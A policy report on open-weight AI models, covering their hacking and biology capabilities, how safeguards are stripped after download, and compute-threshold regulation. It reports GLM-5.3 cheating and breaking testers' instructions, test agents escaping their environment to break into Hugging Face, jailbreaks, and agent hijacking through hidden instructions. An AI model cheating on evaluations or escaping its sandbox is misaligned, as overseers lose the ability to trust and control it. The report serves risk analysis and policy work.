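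Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It never used one to run code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41, with their outer safeguards turned off for the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August newsletter article, cites Kimi K3's failure as a sign that people may be more alarmed about open-weight models than the threat warrants.

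Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws and trailed only those two at writing exploits. Z.ai had trained it specifically for these tasks by letting it practise in controlled environments.

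Outside tests broadly support Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. That paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. At Epoch AI, which has less of an interest, Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model identified what each fix repaired and built attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Opening a malicious web page could have been enough for a user to lose their saved passwords.

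Tests by the security company Irregular show how quickly reliability has improved. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often completed the first stage of a long attack but never finished one. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches, but still solved none of the hardest problems. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October GLM-5.3 carried out attacks with several stages. In a separate evaluation, it also broke the testers' instructions. That matters to honest companies too, because a model that cheats in a test might also break the rules when it works on their own systems.

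AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which extends the record to December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. That lag had hardly changed since July, but over the same period open-weight models had gone from stalling a third of the way through an undefended network to getting through defended ones. The danger depends on what these models can do, so it keeps growing while they follow a fast-moving frontier at a steady lag.

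Anyone can download the largest of these models, but running them takes data-centre chips, which a lone criminal would have to rent. However, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

### What is known about biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons than on hacking, partly because testers can't safely ask a model to help make a real weapon. They usually test the model's knowledge instead.

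Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what might happen if someone tampered with the model to make it dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological capabilities available to the public, and published the weights.

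A year later, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody has published repeated measurements for biology like AISI's for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

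A rougher argument, based on general ability, is still worrying. If downloadable models lag closed ones by less than a year, anyone can now get models about as able as the closed ones whose developers added biological safeguards in 2025, and use them without those safeguards. Zhang also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

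A person who knows how to grow a virus still needs equipment, materials and practice, and these tests don't show whether a novice with an open-weight model could succeed. If better tests later reveal a greater risk, a developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them.

### Why safeguards don't survive a download

Open-weight developers vary in how much effort they put into safeguards. GLM-5.2's results depended on how the testers asked. SaferAI reported that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biological tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

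CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more cautious. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state such a purpose, and criminals can leave out their motives. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

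GLM-5.3 seems no better protected. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that failed against Claude to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Some closed models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those faults for all users.

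More effort by Z.ai would protect people who use its hosted service, but it would do much less about copies on other people's machines. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a person who runs the model can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. People have already shared thousands of open-weight language models altered to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

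An honest company may also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because post-training on harmless examples sometimes does this. A law firm that trains a model on contracts could end up with one that is more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an intruder or a dishonest employee might take advantage of that. Firms should therefore repeat the safety tests after post-training a model, but few have reason to think of it.

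For such companies, a more likely danger is agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. Against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

Companies can also add their own protection. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that self-hosts could use it to replace some of the filtering it lost when it left a provider, but a criminal would not install it.

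### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising idea is to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by filtering out documents related to biological threats before pretraining. The resulting models knew much less about the subject, and further training did not easily restore the knowledge.

Filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, as Casper and colleagues note, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has a clear advantage over training a model to refuse, because someone can train the model to stop refusing and then use the knowledge it still has, but they would have to teach virology to a model that never learned it.

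Later results are mixed. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues say the details of the filter may matter, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters to compare them. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, perhaps because a model can infer a missing topic from related material. A larger model might infer more, so a filter that succeeds on a small research model could fail on a future Kimi model. A model could also get the missing information by searching the internet or from papers a user supplies.

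Filtering is least likely to help with hacking, because the knowledge needed to repair a software flaw can also be used to exploit it. A developer that removed this knowledge would have a poor coding model, and many customers want Kimi and GLM for coding.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a company that downloads finished weights can't do it. An organisation that pretrains its own model can, often with little loss of usefulness, because a model for assessing loan applications doesn't need virology data. In this respect, the rare organisation that trains from scratch could end up with a safer model than one that starts from someone else's weights.

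### How much does one more release add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. If a model gives a terrorist instructions that are already in a library, restricting the model won't stop the terrorist. Anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models should therefore identify a specific threat, establish what people could already do without such models and how well existing defences worked, and show what the models change. When the paper appeared, most research on misuse had not done this.

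The argument was a useful correction in 2024, when much of the concern was about models that could do little more than repeat what was online. It is harder to apply now because the answer depends on what a model is compared with. Kimi K3 got only six steps further into AISI's simulated network than GLM-5.2, but it might let a criminal carry out an entire attack that would be impossible for them without AI. A developer can nearly always find a recent rival model that makes its own release look harmless. If every developer does this, the danger can grow a lot even if each release adds little. Zhang argues that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which researchers struggle to agree on.

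Before August 2026, a criminal who wanted a model as good as GLM-5.3 at writing exploits had to use a closed one, which meant getting past the provider's safeguards and avoiding a ban. After that, the criminal could download one. So the first downloadable model at a given level of ability probably adds the most risk, and a second model at the same level adds much less.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

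Open-weight models also help people who protect computer systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using American closed models, their safeguards blocked its requests, Axios reports. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

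Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital needs longer.

Both have a point. Hugging Face needed help immediately, and a provider's filter could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. But Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large model in an emergency, and most hospitals don't. A provider could also have solved the problem by verifying security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. The episode is a better argument for doing that than for publishing models that can break into networks.

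Z.ai makes a broader case for publishing. According to Axios, the company claims on a new disclosure site that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It also offers free scans to people who maintain open-source software. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities could help defenders. But a defender must deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

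### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

Some researchers regard the lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones as the main protection. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that governments could not keep a dangerous capability rare for long and should use the delay to prepare. AISI takes a similar view of hacking, saying that defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable.

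In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 became available to download in August, so the defenders' head start lasted less than five months.

Whether that was enough depends on the slowest step. Suppose a defender got access in April and took a month to find a flaw, and the software's developer took two more months to publish a fix. A hospital that installed the fix within a month would be safe by August. One that took three months would be exposed until October. (These times are only illustrative, but many organisations update their systems slowly.)

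The Firefox experiment also showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix, which reveals where the flaw is, into an attack before users received the update. Publishing more fixes therefore also gives attackers more opportunities, unless software companies deliver updates much faster. In June the intelligence chiefs of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that disputes in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

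A five-month lag is far less useful against biological weapons. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer, and stockpiling protective equipment takes years. If an open-weight model could help a novice start an epidemic, a short lag would mostly give defenders a warning rather than time to prepare.

### Who pays for a free model?

A company that downloads open weights may pay the developer nothing. It spends money on chips, engineers and electricity, but none of that money goes to developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Corporate self-hosting can therefore make open-weight models stronger only if it benefits their developers some other way.

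Z.ai gets much more money from investors than from customers. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and has doubled every year since 2022. The company went public in January 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Widespread use of free models may help persuade investors that paying customers will follow, so self-hosting could help Z.ai raise money without producing any sales.

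Other backers have different reasons to want open-weight models to succeed.

| Who pays | What they gain | Does self-hosting add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in developers such as Z.ai | Higher share prices if free use leads to sales | Somewhat, by making the models popular |
| Cloud companies such as Alibaba and Amazon | Sales of computing power | Yes, if the organisation rents its machines |
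| Chip makers such as Nvidia | Sales of chips | Yes |
| States | Independence and influence | Only as a sign that the policy is working |
| Sellers of hosting such as Fireworks AI | Models they can sell without training them | No, since self-hosting customers don't need them |

Chip makers and cloud companies have the clearest commercial reason to pay for a model and then give it away. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, and every organisation that runs one needs chips. Amazon can earn money from Ergo when customers rent machines to run it. A state may not need to earn anything from a model. The Swiss consortium trained its national model with public money, and Xi Jinping has publicly backed open weights.

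Hosting companies now handle much of the traffic to open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Some of what customers pay hosting companies may reach developers through licence agreements like the one Moonshot requires for Kimi K3. If business demand for open-weight models is paying for the next Kimi, most of the money probably comes from this hosted use rather than from businesses running the models in-house.

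A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer's training budget doubles every year, and in-house demand increases it by a share *x*. The developer reaches any given budget earlier by

12 × log₂(1 + *x*) months.

If in-house demand adds 10% to developers' funding, the next model arrives about seven weeks earlier, which would matter when the lag is only a few months. If it adds 1%, the model arrives about five days earlier. The lower figure seems more realistic for self-hosting, which sends developers little money. These estimates assume that ability depends only on money, and nobody knows how much in-house demand really adds.

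Recent history gives little sign that Western corporate demand strongly affects how fast open-weight models improve. Large American companies moved their spending away from these models during 2025, yet the models stayed around three to five months behind the frontier in general ability. The companies' total AI spending was growing quickly, so a smaller share could still have been more money, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies with customers of their own. But if Western corporate demand were the main driver of progress, these models should have fallen further behind.

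Corporate demand could also change the models developers publish. Companies that use AI agents want models that resist hijacking, which may be one reason GLM-5.2 resists it well. They have much less reason to want models that refuse requests about viruses, and may complain when refusals interfere with legitimate security work. Their demand might therefore make open-weight models safer for the companies themselves without making them safer for anyone else.

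Finally, free use gives developers a reason to stop publishing weights, because customers who might have paid for hosted access can run the model themselves instead. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, although it still published weaker Qwen models. Meta, which had published Llama's weights for years, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, according to the data behind Epoch AI's index. Organisations that self-host therefore depend on companies that may soon prefer to sell them hosted access.

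## Can in-house developers reach the frontier, and can compute rules reach them?

If developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models, an organisation that wanted its own powerful model would have to pretrain one. Hardly any could match the leaders, because a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The European Union and California place duties on developers that train with more than a set amount of computation, and New York soon will. These laws would cover almost any organisation that managed a frontier run. But most organisations that train AI in-house start from someone else's weights, and their training usually uses far too little computation for the laws to apply.

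### What a frontier model costs to train

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use for comparison, can in theory do almost 10^15 operations a second. In real training it does perhaps 4 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take one H100 about 40,000 years. Renting enough H100s to do the training would cost about $700 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour each.

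A company can't make up for a small cluster by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is wasteful, since a developer who started later with better chips and methods would end up with a better model. Matching Grok 4 in nine months would take about 53,000 H100s.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the leading developers have released newer models since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. If the trend has continued, today's largest training run uses nearly ten times as much computation as Grok 4's did. Known costs have risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive known run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. That may be because developers no longer reveal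 enough for anyone to estimate the cost of their newest models.

The final run is also only part of the expense, because developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains. A newcomer would have to repeat many of these experiments to find out what works. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although much of that presumably went on serving customers.

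South Korea's government-run "sovereign AI" project is an example of what developers can train on a smaller budget. It includes A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, or weights, of which it uses 33 billion for each token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train the model for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip performed 9 × 10^14 operations a second, training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which the same chips would need more than 30 years to match.

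Epoch AI concluded that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, such as some Chinese developers, probably can't make up the whole gap with better methods. They might invent such methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments. They might also copy the leaders' methods, which can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a rival trains its imitation. A bank or a ministry would usually start much further behind than the companies Epoch AI considered.

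### How many developers have come close

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The 33 came from eleven technology companies, including Google, ByteDance and Mistral, and from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. So an organisation outside the AI industry can reach that level, but the only one among these developers is very rich.

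Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 was well above that, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often estimates the computation from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model with an estimate near a threshold could easily be on the other side of it.

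The total must be higher now. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80, depending on investment) and more than 200 by 2030.

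More developers will pass 10^25 FLOP mainly because that threshold is fixed while everyone's budgets grow, so these forecasts don't mean that the frontier is becoming easier to reach. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year would use at least a tenth of the computation of the largest one, and the number stayed at about 15.

Epoch AI's projection also leaves out post-trained versions of models. For example, it doesn't count DeepSeek's R1 separately from V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Leaving these versions out is sensible for measuring the growth of large training runs, but it excludes most of the models organisations make in-house.

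### Why governments count computation

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI could try to track researchers, data, methods or chips. Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are the easiest to track, for four reasons.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas a published method is available to everyone. Computation can be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Only a few companies can design or make the best chips, or the machines that print their circuits, so a government can influence the whole market through them.

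A compute rule has the most effect before a developer publishes a model's weights, because it helps little once anyone can copy them.

### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission will normally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The lower threshold is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

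| Rule | Threshold | Who has duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Companies that put the model on the EU market | Commission can fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | The same, with heavier duties | Commission can fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training computation | Whoever modified the model | Commission can fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
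| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. An amending law took effect a few days earlier and, according to the law firm Cobalt, extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Systems count as high-risk because of how they are used, such as to screen job applicants, regardless of the size of the training run.

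The American laws set a higher compute threshold and, for their heaviest duties, also consider a company's size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but an amendment replaced this with a revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

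New York's law does not cover most in-house users. Companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU's one-third rule is the only one of these thresholds designed for organisations that change someone else's model. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed number would have been stricter on people who modify large models. The Commission assumes that the original developer can foresee the effects of small modifications and should allow for them. Once a modification is large enough that the original developer could not have foreseen the result, whoever made the modification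 takes on the duties.

### A nine-day training run

The European Commission gives a common formula for estimating training computation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The formula is for models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of them, putting the number of active parameters into the formula gives a good approximation.

Suppose a company downloads Moonshot's original Kimi K2. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company trains it on another 100 billion tokens of its own, far more text than most companies have. This takes

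6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

or less than 1% of the original computation. A cluster of 64 H100s could do it in about nine days, and renting the chips would cost roughly $27,000.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | H100 chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's post-training | 2 × 10^22 | 13,000 | $27,000 |
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 |
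| Pretraining Kimi K2 or A.X K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 million | $4 million |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | $700 million |

The company would have to use about 50 times as much computation to pass the EU's one-third threshold, which would take its 64 chips nearly 15 months.

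The Commission makes an exception if the company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Kimi K2 is below 10^25, so if Moonshot had published nothing about its training, the lower threshold would probably apply, and a company building on the model would pass it after about 174 billion tokens. An organisation that builds on a secretive developer's model could therefore take on duties after a thirtieth as much training as one that builds on a well-documented model of the same size.

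Even serious commercial projects stay below the one-third threshold. Harvey trained its legal model on about 150 B300 chips for two months, which comes to at most 8 × 10^23 FLOP if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second. That would be a third of the compute used to train the original model, Kimi K3, only if K3 had taken less compute than the older and much weaker Kimi K2.

By one executive's rough estimate, by contrast, the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Cursor's Composer 2. If that is right, Cursor added three times the original amount, which is nine times the EU's line. If Kimi K2.5 also took at least as much computation as Kimi K2, the finished model took at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the line for systemic risk. The executive's figure may include operations that the Commission would leave out, and Cursor could argue that a coding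 model is too specialised to be general-purpose. Still, the rule seems able to cover the largest start-ups that build on open weights, which matters because many other companies rely on their models.

The one-third rule is worse at catching modifications that weaken safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so someone can use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it before passing one-third of the original compute. Training away the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission's guidelines could still cover such a change, because they treat the one-third threshold only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that weakens a model's refusals by accident will have no reason to think that this test applies to it.

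### Cheaper training

Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power every year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 10^25 FLOP training run that costs $14 million to rent today would cost about $4 million in three years. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used to train one model, it could do 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

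Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. By those estimates, only o1 is above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer considered advanced, including the original GPT-4, while missing some that are more capable. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

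According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the leading models or affects society as much as they do. Someone has to find out about the model first, which should be easy for a famous model like R1 but much harder for one that a company keeps private.

A government could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest run so far. By Kumar and Manning's figures, a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models a year, which a regulator could handle. But a model doesn't become safer because bigger ones exist. If a model could help a novice make a virus when it came out, it still could three years later, when ten times as many organisations could afford to train one like it. A moving threshold works well for finding new dangers, but a fixed one makes more sense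 for known dangers, even though the number of developers above it keeps growing.

Cheaper training does not help in-house developers reach the frontier, because the leaders benefit from it too and also spend more every year. New dangerous abilities will probably continue to appear first at a few companies that regulators already know. By the time other organisations can afford to train a model with the same abilities, they can usually download one for free.

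### Distillation

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The teacher might write solutions to a million mathematics problems, and the weaker model then learns to imitate them.

Distilling a model takes little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and training a model with 32 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take the cluster of 64 H100s about eight hours. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the resulting model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

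Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, the same amount as in the nine-day example. This shows that even a run that small can matter.

Compute thresholds largely leave out what a student model gains from its teacher. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must generally count the computation used to generate private training data, including any discarded answers. But it need not count the computation used to train the teacher, so a model could gain abilities from a training run of 10^26 FLOP while its own total stays below 10^25. The guidelines could hardly include the teacher's training, since a student would then pass the threshold merely by learning from a few thousand answers.

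Distillation has limits, though. Epoch AI's best guess is that it reduces the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. Some of its better evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs its own reinforcement learning, which takes more computation and a lot of engineering.

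A student model also needs access to a teacher model. If the teacher is closed, its provider can look for and ban customers who collect answers in bulk, or offer its strongest model only to customers it trusts. An organisation that has left its provider completely can't distil that provider's models. It can distil open-weight models freely, but the result is mainly a smaller, cheaper version of a model it could already download.

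### Computation at the time of use

A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model do more work on each task, such as reasoning for longer or trying a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training computation and none attaches a duty to computation at the time of use. It suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. That looks optimistic for most tasks, because extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer.

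Hacking is one of the tasks where success can be checked, since an exploit either works or doesn't. A model with 32 billion active parameters needs roughly 64 billion operations to process a token, so a hundred attempts of a million tokens each would take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at a tenth of the training speed, the attempts would take about 44 chip-hours and cost about $90.

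The cost of the extra work restrains ordinary businesses, because they must pay it on every request. A company whose staff send a million requests a day can't afford to have the model try each one a hundred times. An attacker may need only one success, so this weakness in the thresholds matters more for misuse than for anything an honest company is likely to do with its own model.

A shortage of chips still limits how many people can do this at once, and large users must buy or rent a lot of hardware. But these limits are weakening. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

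### Training across several sites

Chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one data centre or a few well-connected ones. Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their updates.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run over several of its own clusters, while in decentralised training, volunteers contribute machines. A government could order one organisation to stop, but it might find nobody able to shut down a run shared by a thousand volunteers in thirty countries.

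Distributed training makes large runs harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would normally have to look only for a data centre of that size, which would be hard to hide. If the developer could split the run across 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each, inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides its work so that each part falls below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split their deposits.

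So far, people have trained only small models this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the largest trained across continents at about 10 billion parameters, while A.X K2 has 688 billion. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Somebody still has to obtain 100,000 H100s, which is why Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain useful. A site with 5,000 H100s also uses as much electricity as several thousand homes.

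Outsiders can already locate much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and planning permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of it. A developer hiding a frontier training run would have to use the other 56%, which is presumably spread over many smaller sites. An intelligence agency with better satellites and access to electricity records could probably find many of those.

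All this matters for a treaty that some country might want to break, but very little for in-house AI, because a company that post-trains a model on 64 chips can fit them in a single room and isn't hiding anything.

### Rented chips and private ones

Some self-hosting organisations rent their machines from cloud companies, and a government could require those companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but it usually doesn't know what the customer is computing. Many customers chose to self-host to keep that private.

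Checks of this kind would work well for large runs. Doing 10^25 FLOP in a month would take nearly 10,000 H100s, and few customers rent that many. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If those five checked their customers and shared their findings, a developer would struggle to rent a frontier-sized cluster anonymously or to assemble one from several accounts. The checks would also close a gap in export controls, because Chinese developers who can't buy the best American chips can sometimes rent them through the cloud, as Epoch AI notes.

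The nine-day run would look like thousands of other jobs. A cloud company could record the customer's name, which might help investigators after a crime, but it couldn't tell from the use of 64 chips whether the customer was a law firm or a group trying to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

If the organisation buys its own chips and puts them in its basement, even that check disappears.

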